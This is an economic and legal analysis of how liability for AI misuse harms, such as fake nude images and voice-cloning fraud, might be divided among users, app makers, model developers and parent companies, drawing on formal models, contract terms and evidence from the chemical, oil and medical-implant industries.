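Hay and Spier find that if customers can pay for all the harm they do, only the customers should be liable. Customers will then take care, and they will pay extra for a safer product because it reduces the damages they expect to owe. Competing makers will therefore supply one.

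Holding customers liable stops working when they have little money. Someone who could never pay damages has no reason to pay extra for a gun lock, so makers have no reason to fit one. Hay and Spier propose *residual-manufacturer liability*, under which the customer pays as much of the damages as possible and the maker pays the rest. If a customer with $5,000 does $100,000 of harm, the maker owes $95,000. As long as all customers are alike, no other form of strict liability does better. The maker invests the right amount in safety and the price rises to cover the remaining harm, although customers still take too little care.

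Holding the maker liable can backfire when some customers do much more harm than others. Suppose a product costs $10 to make. Of every 100 customers, 99 harm nobody and value the product at $12.99 each. The other one does $300 of harm and values it at $310.01. None of them can pay damages. If only customers are liable, competition keeps the price at $10 and everybody buys. If the maker must pay for the harm, it has to recover an average of $3 per customer, so the price rises to $13 and the harmless customers stop buying. The maker must then charge the remaining harmful customers $310 each, which they are still willing to pay. The harm is as great as before, and the 99 harmless customers go without a product they valued at more than it cost to make.

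In this example the maker can neither make the product safer nor tell its customers apart. A developer that hosts an image model can do both to some extent, by adding a filter and suspending repeat offenders. The warning applies better to misuse that looks like lawful use. If a voice-cloning company could respond to liability only by raising its price, it might lose the people who record audiobooks and keep the fraudsters, who make more money from each recording.

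Hay and Spier also considered requiring users to buy insurance. That would raise the cost of using a dangerous product, but it would not by itself give the maker a reason to design a safer one. They left open what to do when several companies contribute to a harm. For example, they asked whether the suppliers of the fertiliser, diesel fuel and rented truck used in the 1995 bombing of a federal building in Oklahoma City should all pay.

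### One model developer and several app makers

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, analyses a chain in which one model developer serves several competing businesses, which correspond to app makers. Tsoy's example is a group of travel agencies that use a chatbot to deal with customers. The chatbot cuts their costs, but it sometimes does something harmful, such as giving unqualified legal advice, and the agency then pays in penalties or lost reputation. The companies act in this order:

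1. The developer decides how much to spend on making the model safe.
2. Each app maker bargains with the developer over its access fee.
3. Each app maker decides how much to spend on safety training of its own.
4. The app makers compete for customers.

Tsoy measures safety work by the amount of training data used for it. The developer's data help every app maker, but each app maker's own data suit its business better. In the basic version, only the app makers bear the cost of accidents.

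An app maker keeps adding data until the next piece would cost more than it saves. This leads to the following rule:

k = max(0, T − n^ρ), where T = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β))

Here k is the amount the app maker adds and n is the amount the developer has already supplied. The number ρ, between 0 and 1, determines how much of the developer's work carries over to the app maker's business. The app maker's target, T, rises with b, the accident costs that more data could remove, and with A, which measures how much the app maker's profit falls when its costs go up. The target falls when λ, the price of data, rises. The rate at which accidents decline as data accumulate is described by β.

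The app maker adds only as much safety work as it needs to reach its target, given what the developer has done. If the target is 100 and the developer's work contributes 60, the app maker adds 40. If the developer's work contributes 120, the app maker adds nothing. Extra work by the developer therefore makes the app safer only once the developer's contribution exceeds the target. Until then, the app maker reduces its own work to match, and safety stays the same.

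The developer may invest too little because it profits from safety only through its fees. A safer model saves each app maker money, but the developer must bargain for a share of that saving and never gets all of it. If it gets half and ρ is 0.5, Tsoy's formulas imply that it supplies only a quarter of the safety data that would be best for the industry, provided the app makers would add their own data in either case. Their apps end up just as safe, but each app maker pays separately for work the developer could have done once for all of them. They would all gain by paying the developer to do more, but each negotiates its own fee, so this doesn't happen.

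Competing app makers generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because each wants lower accident costs than its rivals. But fierce competition can also reduce safety spending, because it shrinks their profits and leaves them less to gain from preventing accidents.

Tsoy then considers making the developer liable as well. If the law adds new damages to what the app makers already pay, the companies save more by preventing accidents, which gives them a reason to spend more on safety. But the damages also make the whole business less profitable, which gives them a reason to spend less. Safety spending rises if precautions can prevent most of the harm, and it may fall if the companies would owe much of the money no matter how careful they were.

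If the law changes how damages are divided between the developer and the app makers but not the total, only the developer's fee changes. A developer that expects to pay more in damages charges more, and the app makers can afford the higher fee because they owe less. Safety spending and profits stay the same. If real companies behaved this way, the total that the developer and the app maker owed would matter much more than which of them the victim sued.

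That result depends on conditions that often don't hold in misuse cases. The developer and the app maker must be able to bargain over the app maker's safety work as well as the fee, and both must be able to pay what they owe. In Tsoy's model, the companies care about accidents only because accidents cost them money, so a stranger depicted in a fake nude affects their decisions only if she can make one of them pay or damage its reputation. The model also covers only smaller errors that become rarer in a predictable way as companies add training data. It excludes catastrophic risk, so it can't show whether liability would lead a developer to guard against a rare disaster big enough to bankrupt it.

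### When weak regulation makes products less safe

In Tsoy's model, a legal minimum for safety never reduces safety spending, although a very strict one can drive companies out of the market. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, find that weak regulation can reduce safety. In their model, one developer and one app maker first agree how to share revenue. The developer then chooses how safe to make the AI model, and the app maker decides how much safety to add.

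In the simplest version of the model, revenue depends only on safety. Suppose the developer and the app maker split revenue equally, and every cost and revenue figure is set to 1. Without regulation, the developer brings safety up to 0.25 and the app maker adds another 0.25, for a total of 0.5. Now suppose a regulator requires the app maker, but not the developer, to reach 0.49. The product is already safer than that, but the developer now knows that the app maker must reach 0.49 even if the developer does nothing. The developer stops investing and its profit goes up. The app maker makes the entire safety investment and loses nearly all its profit, and the product's safety falls slightly, to 0.49.

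Regulating both companies can work much better. If the developer must reach a safety level of 0.5 and the app maker must raise it to 1, safety doubles and both companies earn more than they did without regulation. They could not reach this result through promises alone, because the app maker acts last and would profit by doing less than it had promised.

Tsoy attributes the disagreement partly to the cost formula that Laufer and colleagues use. Under that formula, an unregulated app maker adds the same amount of safety however little the developer has done, so a developer that neglects safety ends up with a worse product and less revenue. A minimum safety requirement for the app maker removes that penalty. In Tsoy's model, app makers already raise safety to a target voluntarily, so a minimum below that target has no effect.

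Which is more realistic probably depends on the safeguard. An app maker can make up for a developer's failure to check users' ages, but it can't easily change what a hosted model can draw. Laufer and colleagues studied minimum standards, not damages, but negligence law could have a similar effect. If courts expected a little care from app makers and none from developers, developers might leave safety to their customers.

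### A worked example with a parent company

Neither analysis includes a parent company or a company that can't pay its damages, but an invented example can include both. The example uses the parent, the model company and the independent app maker from the hypothetical case. The app's users do $10 million of harm a year, and three precautions are available.

| Precaution | Who can take it | Yearly cost | Harm prevented |
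| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Filter in the model | Model company | $1 million | $6 million |
| Checks on users and their photographs | App maker | $0.5 million | $2 million |
| Review of the model company's safety tests | Parent | $0.5 million | $1 million |

Each precaution prevents more harm than it costs. All three together cost $2 million and leave $1 million of harm, so the total cost to society falls from $10 million to $3 million.

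In this example, courts can collect nothing from the users, up to $1 million a year from the app maker, up to $2.5 million from the model company and any amount from the parent. Every victim sues and wins. Each company does whatever costs it least, and the parent counts the model company's losses as its own. The companies pay for precautions with revenue that victims could not have collected. Without that last assumption, a company heading for bankruptcy might spend freely on precautions, since victims would otherwise take the money.

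| Who is liable | Precautions taken | Harm that remains | Total cost | Victims collect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| User only | None | $10 million | $10 million | Nothing |
| App maker only | None | $10 million | $10 million | $1 million |
| Model company only | None | $10 million | $10 million | $2.5 million |
| Parent and model company | Filter and review | $3 million | $4.5 million | $3 million |
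| Parent and model company, with app checks required by the licence | All three | $1 million | $3 million | $1 million |
| Group and app maker jointly, with a 70/30 split between them | All three | $1 million | $3 million | $1 million |

If only the user is liable, the companies owe nothing and have no legal reason to spend money on safety. If only the app maker is liable, it owes $10 million but can lose no more than $1 million. Its checks would reduce the harm to $8 million, but it would still lose $1 million, so it would gain nothing financially by paying for them.

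Making only the model company liable fails for the same reason, even though more money is at stake. The filter would leave $4 million of harm, which is more than the $2.5 million a court can collect. Taking all three precautions would cost $2 million and leave $1 million in damages, for a total of $3 million. The group does better by taking none and losing $2.5 million.

Once the parent must pay too, the group faces the full $10 million. The filter saves it $6 million and costs $1 million, and the review saves it $1 million and costs $0.5 million. The app maker's checks would save the group another $2 million, so it would require them in the licence even if it had to lower its fee by the $0.5 million they cost. But the group may be unable to enforce that term if it has given the app maker a copy of the model and can't cut off access. In that case, the app maker doesn't do the checks, and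 the total cost is $4.5 million.

Under joint and several liability, the app maker has a financial reason to run the checks even if no licence term requires them. After the filter and the review, $3 million of harm remains, and the app maker's 30 percent share is $900,000. Spending $500,000 on the checks would reduce that share to $300,000, a saving of $600,000. The app maker has this incentive only because the group has already reduced the harm. With $10 million of harm, the app maker's share would be $3 million, far more than it could pay, and the checks would save it nothing.

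The split of damages also matters, because the app maker takes its precaution only if its share is more than 25 percent and less than 50 percent. With a smaller share, the checks would cost the app maker more than they save it. With a larger share, the checks plus its share of the remaining damages would cost more than the $1 million it would lose by doing nothing.

If the model company alone is liable again and the other assumptions stay the same, the group's precautions depend on how much courts can collect from that company. If courts can collect $2.9 million, the group still takes no precautions. If they can collect $3.1 million and the licence can require the app checks, the group adopts all three precautions, because doing so brings its total cost down to $3 million. If the licence can't require the app checks, the group adopts the filter and the review only when courts can collect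 more than $4.5 million.

A law that made the model company keep enough money available could therefore improve safety as much as making the parent liable. A requirement set slightly too low would bring victims more money but prevent no harm. Compulsory insurance would improve safety as much as an adequate requirement only if the insurer charged less to companies that took precautions.

Fewer victims would sue than assumed here, because many never learn whose model made the image. If victims recovered damages for only a fifth of the harm, group liability would still give the group a financial reason to fund the filter, but not the review or the app checks, each of which would cost more than it saved in damages.

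### How developers' contracts divide the risk

In the example, a licence improves safety by requiring the app maker to check its users. The standard contracts of two large developers rely more on general usage rules and on terms that set who pays when someone breaks those rules.

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* cover businesses that build its models into their products. Anthropic promises to defend these customers against claims that their authorised use of its models, or the resulting output, infringes intellectual property, but it makes no such promise about other harm. The customer must defend and indemnify Anthropic when someone sues over use that breaks Anthropic's usage policy, including use by the customer's users. The customer's indemnity doesn't apply to the extent that the claim arises from Anthropic's fraud, wilful misconduct, violation of law or breach of the agreement.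 Ordinary carelessness isn't a listed exception, though a court might treat some careless conduct as a violation of law.

The May 2025 version of OpenAI's agreement with business customers went further, requiring them to indemnify OpenAI against claims related to their applications, as well as claims over prohibited use and anything they put into the model or got out of it. The indemnity section made no exception for harm caused by a fault in the model. In return, OpenAI again made a promise about intellectual property, which its *Service terms*, updated in November 2026, extend to claims over the model's output.

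This division makes some sense because the developer chose the training data, so it is well placed to bear the risk of copyright claims, while the app maker knows more about its users. It makes less sense for harm that the developer could have prevented with a filter. App makers could demand a lower fee for taking on that risk, as Tsoy's analysis suggests they would, but small app makers have little bargaining power.

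A full indemnity would prevent the best result in the worked example. Suppose the companies are jointly liable, but the app maker has agreed to reimburse the group for everything. After the filter and the review, $3 million of harm remains. The app maker owes all of it but can pay only $1 million. Adding its checks would reduce the harm to $1 million, but the app maker would owe all of that and still lose $1 million. It therefore skips the checks, and the total cost rises from $3 million to $4.5 million. The group still pays for the filter and the review because it must cover whatever the app maker can't.

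The group could fix this by making the checks a condition of the licence. Developers already have ways to enforce such a condition. Anthropic's terms, for example, require customers to answer reasonable questions about how they use its models and allow Anthropic to suspend customers who break its policies.

Most software contracts also cap what one company can recover from the other. Both developers set the cap at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months, but exempt indemnities from it. The app maker's promise to cover misuse claims is therefore limited only by what the app maker can pay.

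A contract that caps the developer's liability at one year's fees doesn't bind the victim, but it may limit what the app maker can recover from the developer. Suppose an app maker pays $100,000 a year for a model and has to pay a victim $1 million because of a defect in it. Under the cap, the app maker might get back only $100,000, whatever share of the blame a court assigned to the developer. Making the app maker pay first would then give the developer little reason to fix the model.

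Caps like these are common well beyond the two developers. Mack, in *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law*, used figures from TermScout, a company that rates technology contracts:

| Term | AI vendors | Online software generally |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vendor caps its own liability | 88% | 81% |
| Contract caps the customer's liability | 38% | 44% |
| Vendor promises to comply with all applicable laws | 17% | 36% |

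AI vendors thus protected themselves somewhat more, and their customers somewhat less, than other software companies did. Mack doesn't say how many AI contracts the sample contained, so the smaller differences may mean little. Common Paper, which sells contract software, reports that 96 percent of online software agreements in its 2026 data set the general cap equal to the fees.

Developers use their consumer terms to place responsibility on users. Treude (2026), in *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering*, compared 14 policy documents covering nine AI coding tools. The documents generally gave users rights in the output and made them responsible for the consequences. Some, including Replit's and Cursor's, also required users to indemnify the company. Anthropic's consumer terms limited its total liability to the greater of $100 and the amount the user had paid.

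Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026), in *Terms of (Ab)Use*, found that the consumer terms of all six chatbots they studied, including ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek, made users solely responsible for keeping outputs within the provider's rules, while giving them no information about how the model worked. They think some of these terms may be unfair under EU consumer law.

That objection is persuasive when a user asks an innocent question and gets a harmful answer. It is much weaker when a user sets out to make a fake nude, because that user deserves the blame. But even then, terms like these have the same weakness as xAI's indemnity claim against a Grok user, because the user probably can't pay.

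One term in Treude's comparison does reward safeguards, because business customers lose OpenAI's protection against claims over output if they switched off or ignored relevant filtering or safety features. A developer could make a similar offer for misuse by agreeing to share the damages with any app maker that had checked its users properly. Neither Anthropic's terms nor OpenAI's agreement includes such an offer.

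### What insurance leaves out

Insurance could let a small app maker pay damages that exceed its own funds. The law firm Honigman warns that the usual policy for technology companies, called errors and omissions insurance, often excludes losses that AI systems are especially likely to cause, such as those from invented facts, intellectual property infringement and private data in a model's output. A developer that has promised to indemnify its customers may therefore have no insurance to cover that promise. Business customers can't rely on such a policy of their own either, because insurers design it for companies that supply technology.

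Honigman also says that most AI vendors' contracts apply the 12-month cap to indemnities. The Anthropic and OpenAI terms don't, so how much protection a customer has depends on its own contract.

Honigman's examples don't include deliberate misuse. Whether a policy covers a fake nude depends on its wording. An exclusion for anything an AI system generates would apply whether the user made the image by accident or on purpose. An app maker might also have trouble insuring a tool it advertised for undressing people, since insurers are reluctant to cover harm that a policyholder expects to cause.

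An insurance exclusion for AI can affect safety as well as compensation. Suppose $800,000 of the $1 million that courts could collect from the app maker in the worked example came from an insurance policy, and the insurer then excluded AI. The app maker could then lose only $200,000, which is less than the cost of checking its users, so it would stop checking them. Under joint liability, victims would still collect in full from the parent, but harm would rise from $1 million to $3 million a year. For a rich developer, an exclusion might instead create more reason to pay for the filter, because the developer could no longer pass the damages to an insurer.

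## Evidence from other industries on how parents and suppliers respond

Companies don't always react to liability as economists' formulas predict, so researchers have studied how they responded in industries where the legal risk changed suddenly for some companies and not for others. The best evidence on parent companies comes from chemical pollution, and the best on suppliers from medical implants.

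### Chemical plants whose parents gained protection

The 1998 *Bestfoods* ruling, which limited when a parent must pay to clean up its subsidiary's pollution, created something close to an experiment. Until then, American appeal courts in some regions made a parent pay if it controlled the subsidiary, or merely had the power to, while courts in others required the government to pierce the corporate veil. The ruling gave new protection to parents with plants in the stricter regions and changed little elsewhere. About half of the plants were in each group.

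Pat Akey and Ian Appel used this difference in their economics paper *The Limits of Limited Liability* (2021). Plants must tell the US Environmental Protection Agency how many pounds of each listed toxic chemical they release. Akey and Appel studied these reports from 1994 to 2003 for plants belonging to nearly 7,000 parent companies. They compared plants in different regions that had the same parent, and adjusted for changes in how companies everywhere used each chemical.

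In the five years after the ruling, plants whose parents had gained protection released 5 to 9 percent more toxic waste into the ground than the comparison plants. The increase was about 17 percent where the parent was publicly traded. Plants with no parent had nothing to gain from the ruling and showed no increase, so a local change such as a weaker economy probably wasn't the cause. Output and employment hardly changed, so the plants were releasing more waste per unit of product.

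The likely reason is that they did less to prevent pollution. Akey and Appel counted the waste-reducing steps that plants reported, not the money they spent. Changes to the production process, such as modifying equipment, fell by 15 to 17 percent according to the paper's introduction, and by as much as 35 percent in some of its estimates. Changes in routine, such as better record keeping, didn't fall.

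A parent's protection matters only if the subsidiary can't pay, and the increase in pollution came from plants with below-average credit scores. The share of plants with a high-risk score also rose by about one percentage point, from an average of 4.3 percent. Parents may have been leaving less money in their subsidiaries, although the extra pollution could also have weakened the subsidiaries' finances. Investors seem to have thought the protection was valuable, because shares in the parents with the most to gain rose by about 1 percent more than others in the days around the Supreme Court hearing, though not when the Court announced its decision.

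One weakness of the study is that plants report their own emissions. Another is that plants in the stricter regions had been doing more to reduce waste before the ruling, so some of the later drop in those efforts may have been a return to normal. The paper measures pounds of waste, not injuries, and it doesn't show whether parents supervised their subsidiaries less closely or approved smaller budgets.

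Another study of chemical companies found a larger difference. One additional layer of companies in a group was associated with 39 percent more toxic emissions (Strategic Management Society, *New study suggests major chemical corporations hide most polluting activities in subsidiaries*). But this is much weaker evidence of cause, because groups with dirtier businesses may choose to have more layers.

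An increase of 5 to 9 percent is modest, and the subsidiaries evidently kept most of their precautions. They were still liable themselves, and a separate federal law regulated waste at working plants. An AI subsidiary usually has fewer detailed safety rules to follow, so its parent's legal protection could matter more. But the protection could also matter less, because many AI subsidiaries can pay their own judgments and a scandal over fake nudes attracts far more attention than waste in a landfill. The pollution results apply best to a corporate group that keeps a risky image app in a small, poorly funded subsidiary.

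### Handing dangerous work to small companies

A large company can also avoid liability by letting someone else do the dangerous work. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, studied this in American industries between 1967 and 1980, focusing on hazards that cause disease many years after exposure, such as workplace carcinogens. Damages can be enormous, and the long delay gives a small company time to pay out its profits and close before anyone sues.

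Ringleb and Wiggins used a regression, a statistical method for separating several influences, and found that the growth of liability in the 1970s was linked to substantial changes in small companies' entry into risky industries. They concluded that large companies might be shedding hazardous work on a significant scale. But counts of new companies don't show who set them up or why. Small companies can also multiply in an industry because technology or regulation has changed, and both changed a lot in the 1970s.

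*Accidents Waiting to Happen* (Alberini and Austin, 1999) describes how Allied Chemical handed production of the pesticide Kepone to a small company, Life Sciences Products, in 1973. Two former Allied employees owned and ran the company. Allied sold it the raw materials and bought the finished pesticide. Kepone dust covered the factory floor, and emissions sometimes stopped traffic nearby. The Environmental Protection Agency fined Life Sciences $3.8 million, but the company was worth $32 at the time and never paid.

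Alberini and Austin then looked for a wider pattern in chemical spills from 1987 to 1995, when American states were adopting strict liability for polluters at different times. They found that strict liability reduced the severity of spills, but only after they allowed for states with serious spills being more likely to adopt it. In the strict-liability states, a larger presence of small companies was associated with more spills, which suggests that those companies had taken on the riskier processes. When they published the study in 2002, Alberini and Austin added that the number of small companies hadn't necessarily grown. That counts against the simplest reading of Ringleb and Wiggins, though large companies could have passed work to small ones that already existed. Alberini and Austin used statewide totals, so they couldn't trace particular work from one company to another.

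In 1990 Congress passed a law that effectively removed the limits on liability for oil spills in American waters, and shipping companies were quite open about how they reacted. *The Judgment Proof Opportunity* (Van 't Veld, Rausser and Simon, 1997) collects press reports of the response. Shell and Elf Aquitaine announced that they would send less oil to the United States in ships they owned or managed. A Texas trader offered to own refiners' oil while it was at sea, and so carry the liability, for at least ten cents a barrel. Some shippers prepared to put each tanker in its own company. Companies with a single ship owned 29.6 percent of the tankers trading with the United States in 1980 and 45.5 percent in 1991, but most of that period preceded the law, so the announcements are better evidence of its effect than the percentages.

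AI developers could respond in either way, by no longer serving risky apps or by licensing their models to a small company that would face the lawsuits instead. The Tennessee teenagers alleged that xAI did the latter, calling the app in their case a "cut-out", but nobody has proved this. The long delay that worried Ringleb and Wiggins is less of a problem with fake nudes, because the harm is immediate and the victim often learns of it within months. But an app maker can disappear quickly, whereas Life Sciences had a factory that officials could find.

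### Texas drillers who had to buy insurance

If companies with few assets take too little care, requiring them to have money available should make them safer. Texas tried this with a 2001 law that required oil and gas producers to buy private insurance for damage they couldn't pay for themselves. Insurers based each producer's premium partly on its ability to cover environmental costs and its safety record, according to the American Economic Association.

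Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, compared how small and large producers responded to the law. Large producers already had assets to lose, so the law changed little for them. Among small producers, environmental results improved substantially and production fell. Most of the lost production moved to larger companies with better environmental records. Some expensive drilling stopped, and Boomhower thinks its social cost may have exceeded its benefit.

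This directly supports compulsory insurance, because the requirement changed behaviour as well as paying for damage. It also shows how behaviour across an industry can change without any company becoming more careful, if business moves from careless companies to careful ones. A weakness is that the large producers took over much of the small producers' business, so the law affected the comparison group too.

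An AI law of this kind would be harder to apply. A Texas insurer could look up a driller's past violations, but a new app maker has no safety record to check. A driller also can't move an oil well abroad, while the operator of a nudification site may be overseas, beyond the reach of American insurance rules. The requirement would work better for app makers that need something only a law-abiding company can get, such as a place in an app store or an account with a large developer.

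### DuPont and the jaw implants

Suppliers have left a market over liability even when winning in court. In the 1980s the American company Vitek was the leading maker of artificial jaw joints. Surgeons then found that the implants were breaking up and damaging bone. Vitek went bankrupt in June 1990, so patients sued DuPont, which had supplied the plastic.

*When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) reports that DuPont then faced 651 lawsuits involving 1,605 patients and their spouses. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but this took ten years and cost more than $40 million. Each implant contained about five cents' worth of its material, and DuPont had earned only a few thousand dollars from them in total. Suppliers of silicone for breast implants faced similar suits at the same time.

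In a January 1993 letter, which Galasso and Luo reprint, DuPont told its customers that it would stop selling materials for permanent implants within about a year. It blamed the "unpredictable and excessive costs" of dealing with implant makers. Makers of temporary implants could still buy them, but only under contracts that dealt with the risk. Dow Chemical and Dow Corning had stopped supplying makers of permanent implants in 1992. In an industry survey, about 60 percent of suppliers said they were unwilling to supply implant makers, mainly because they feared lawsuits. Many of the others demanded indemnities and proof that the buyer had enough insurance to honour them.

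DuPont's new policy covered heart valves and pacemakers as well as the jaw implants that had caused the lawsuits. Galasso and Luo therefore left out jaw and breast implants and compared US patents for all other implants with patents for other medical devices from 1985 to 1995. After 1990, the average category of implant technology produced about one patent application a year, 36 percent fewer than the roughly one and a half implied by the trend in other devices. Applications to sell high-risk implants also fell, by about half in Galasso and Luo's preferred version of the analysis.

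Galasso and Luo compared American and foreign companies to separate the effect of the materials shortage from patients' possible fear of implants and device makers' possible fear of being sued. Foreign companies sold to the same American patients but could buy more easily from suppliers outside the United States. American companies' implant patents fell significantly more than foreign companies' did. The number of implant operations didn't drop noticeably, which also suggests that patients' fear wasn't the cause.

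Patenting began to fall in 1990, two or three years before the big suppliers announced that they were leaving. Galasso and Luo attribute the widening gap to suppliers withdrawing one after another. Some device makers may have seen the shortage coming, but the earliest part of the fall probably had other causes as well.

The number of polymer patents, including DuPont's own, did not fall. The implant market had always been tiny for polymer suppliers, worth about 0.005 percent of what they earned from other industries. Their customers accounted for nearly all the lost innovation. Galasso and Luo put the cost at $4.1 billion a year or more, but they didn't fully count the benefit of having fewer dangerous implants.

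Liability doesn't always reduce innovation. Galasso and Luo cite an earlier study which found that American companies with higher liability insurance costs spent more on research. They cite another which found that medical device patents fell in states that had reduced doctors' liability for malpractice, perhaps because hospitals then had less reason to buy safer equipment. The jaw implant case was so damaging because a few large suppliers served the whole industry and had almost no reason to keep supplying it.

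### The Biomaterials Access Assurance Act

Congress responded in 1998 with the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act. It protects companies that supply raw materials and bulk components for implants, as long as they take no part in designing, testing or producing the implant and what they supply isn't itself dangerous or defective. A supplier that meets these conditions can ask the court to dismiss the claim early.

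The Act's conditions are close to those of the component-parts defence, which DuPont already had. The Act's main benefit was probably to spare suppliers the years of litigation it took to establish that defence. By 2016 suppliers had invoked the Act in five cases, and all five ended in the supplier's favour.

American implant patents began to grow faster soon after the Act, and four or five years later they had returned to their earlier level relative to other devices. They didn't rise above that level, so Galasso and Luo think the inventions missing from the 1990s were lost rather than delayed. They call the evidence on the Act's effect only suggestive. Device makers had also been finding new materials and offering suppliers better indemnities and insurance, which might have caused the recovery without the Act. The statistical difference between the periods before and after the Act is also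 fairly weak.

### Would AI developers behave like DuPont?

Eric Goldman fears that developers would stop serving outside apps. Galasso and Luo also name artificial intelligence as a natural setting for the problem, because AI start-ups depend on large suppliers and may go bankrupt if sued. Some, but not all, of the conditions that drove DuPont out apply to AI.

| | Implant materials around 1990 | AI models |
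| --- | --- | --- |
| Concentration | A few large chemical companies dominated | A few large developers lead, but there are many smaller ones |
| Supplier's income from the risky use | Almost nothing | Almost nothing from a typical small app, but possibly a lot from the developer's own products |
| Ability to monitor customers | The supplier had little idea how well a device worked | Good for requests to a hosted model, none for a downloaded copy |
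| Replacement | Slow and very expensive, and sometimes impossible | Often quick, because the app maker can download another model |

Income is where the comparison worries me-too app makers least and careful small ones most.

An AI developer may earn enough in fees from a popular copy of an existing image app to justify some legal risk, but it won't from a speech therapist's voice-cloning app with forty customers, however carefully she runs it. A developer that reacted as DuPont did would drop her first. It would be slower to drop a risky feature that brings traffic to its own chatbot, as Grok's image tool did. Exposure to liability could therefore lead developers to drop some of their safest customers and keep a profitable source of harm.

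DuPont could refuse to sell to an implant maker, but it couldn't make its plastic work only in safe implants. An AI developer that hosts its model can monitor requests, so it can refuse to undress people in photographs and still serve the same app for everything else. This is a good reason to expect fewer withdrawals over misuse that is obvious from the request. Monitoring doesn't help much with voice cloning, where honest and fraudulent requests may look identical, so developers are more likely to leave that market or demand expensive guarantees.

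The implant makers couldn't easily replace their suppliers. One industry witness told the Senate in 1994 that many materials had no alternative supplier, and others said that finding and testing a replacement was extremely expensive. An app maker that loses access to a hosted model can often switch to a downloadable one, perhaps with worse results. A nudification app that switches is no less dangerous than before. Innovation would suffer less than it did in implants, but safety could suffer more, because the new model's developer can't see or block any requests.

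A company that gives its model away is closest to DuPont's position. It may earn nothing from the apps built on the model, and it can't monitor them. If courts held it liable for what strangers did with the model, it might well stop publishing new models. But while an implant maker eventually ran out of plastic, people could keep using the copies of the model they already have.

### What AI companies have done after lawsuits

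AI companies have changed their products after being sued, but it is often hard to tell whether the lawsuit was the reason. The clearest case is the San Francisco city attorney's suit against nudification sites, after which most of them went offline or stopped serving California. An operator that blocks only the state where it was sued is almost certainly reacting to the suit, though its site remains available everywhere else.

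Character.AI's case is less clear. In October 2025, a year after Megan Garcia sued, the company said it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. It cited news reports and questions from regulators. Much of that news was about the lawsuits, so the lawsuits probably contributed to the decision, but nobody outside the company can say how much. OpenAI announced parental controls for ChatGPT within about a week of being sued in August 2025 by the parents of a 16-year-old who had killed himself. A company can't design such controls in a week, so the suit may have affected when OpenAI announced them, and perhaps how quickly it finished them, more than whether it built them.

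X limited Grok's image tool in January 2026, after an international outcry. The Tennessee teenagers' suit can't explain the limits, because it was filed in March. Other companies have also acted under pressure that had little to do with victims' lawsuits. Civitai banned models of real people because payment companies pressed it to, and Apple removed undressing apps after a watchdog reported them. Both withdrawals were narrow and aimed at the harmful use, whereas DuPont stopped supplying material for heart valves because of litigation over jaw implants.

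There is even less evidence that companies have changed their corporate structure in response to lawsuits. Google's 2024 deal with Character.AI left the app in a separate company, but the two announced it about two months before Garcia sued. OpenAI's 2025 reorganisation gave its foundation a safety committee partly because California's attorney general wanted one, not because an injured person had won damages. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, weeks after the scandal over Grok's images, although a group that wanted above all to protect its assets would have kept the rocket business separate from the chatbot. Musk controlled both companies and had other reasons to combine them, such as raising money for AI. The purchase shows that such considerations can outweigh liability, but it doesn't show that liability is unimportant to corporate groups.
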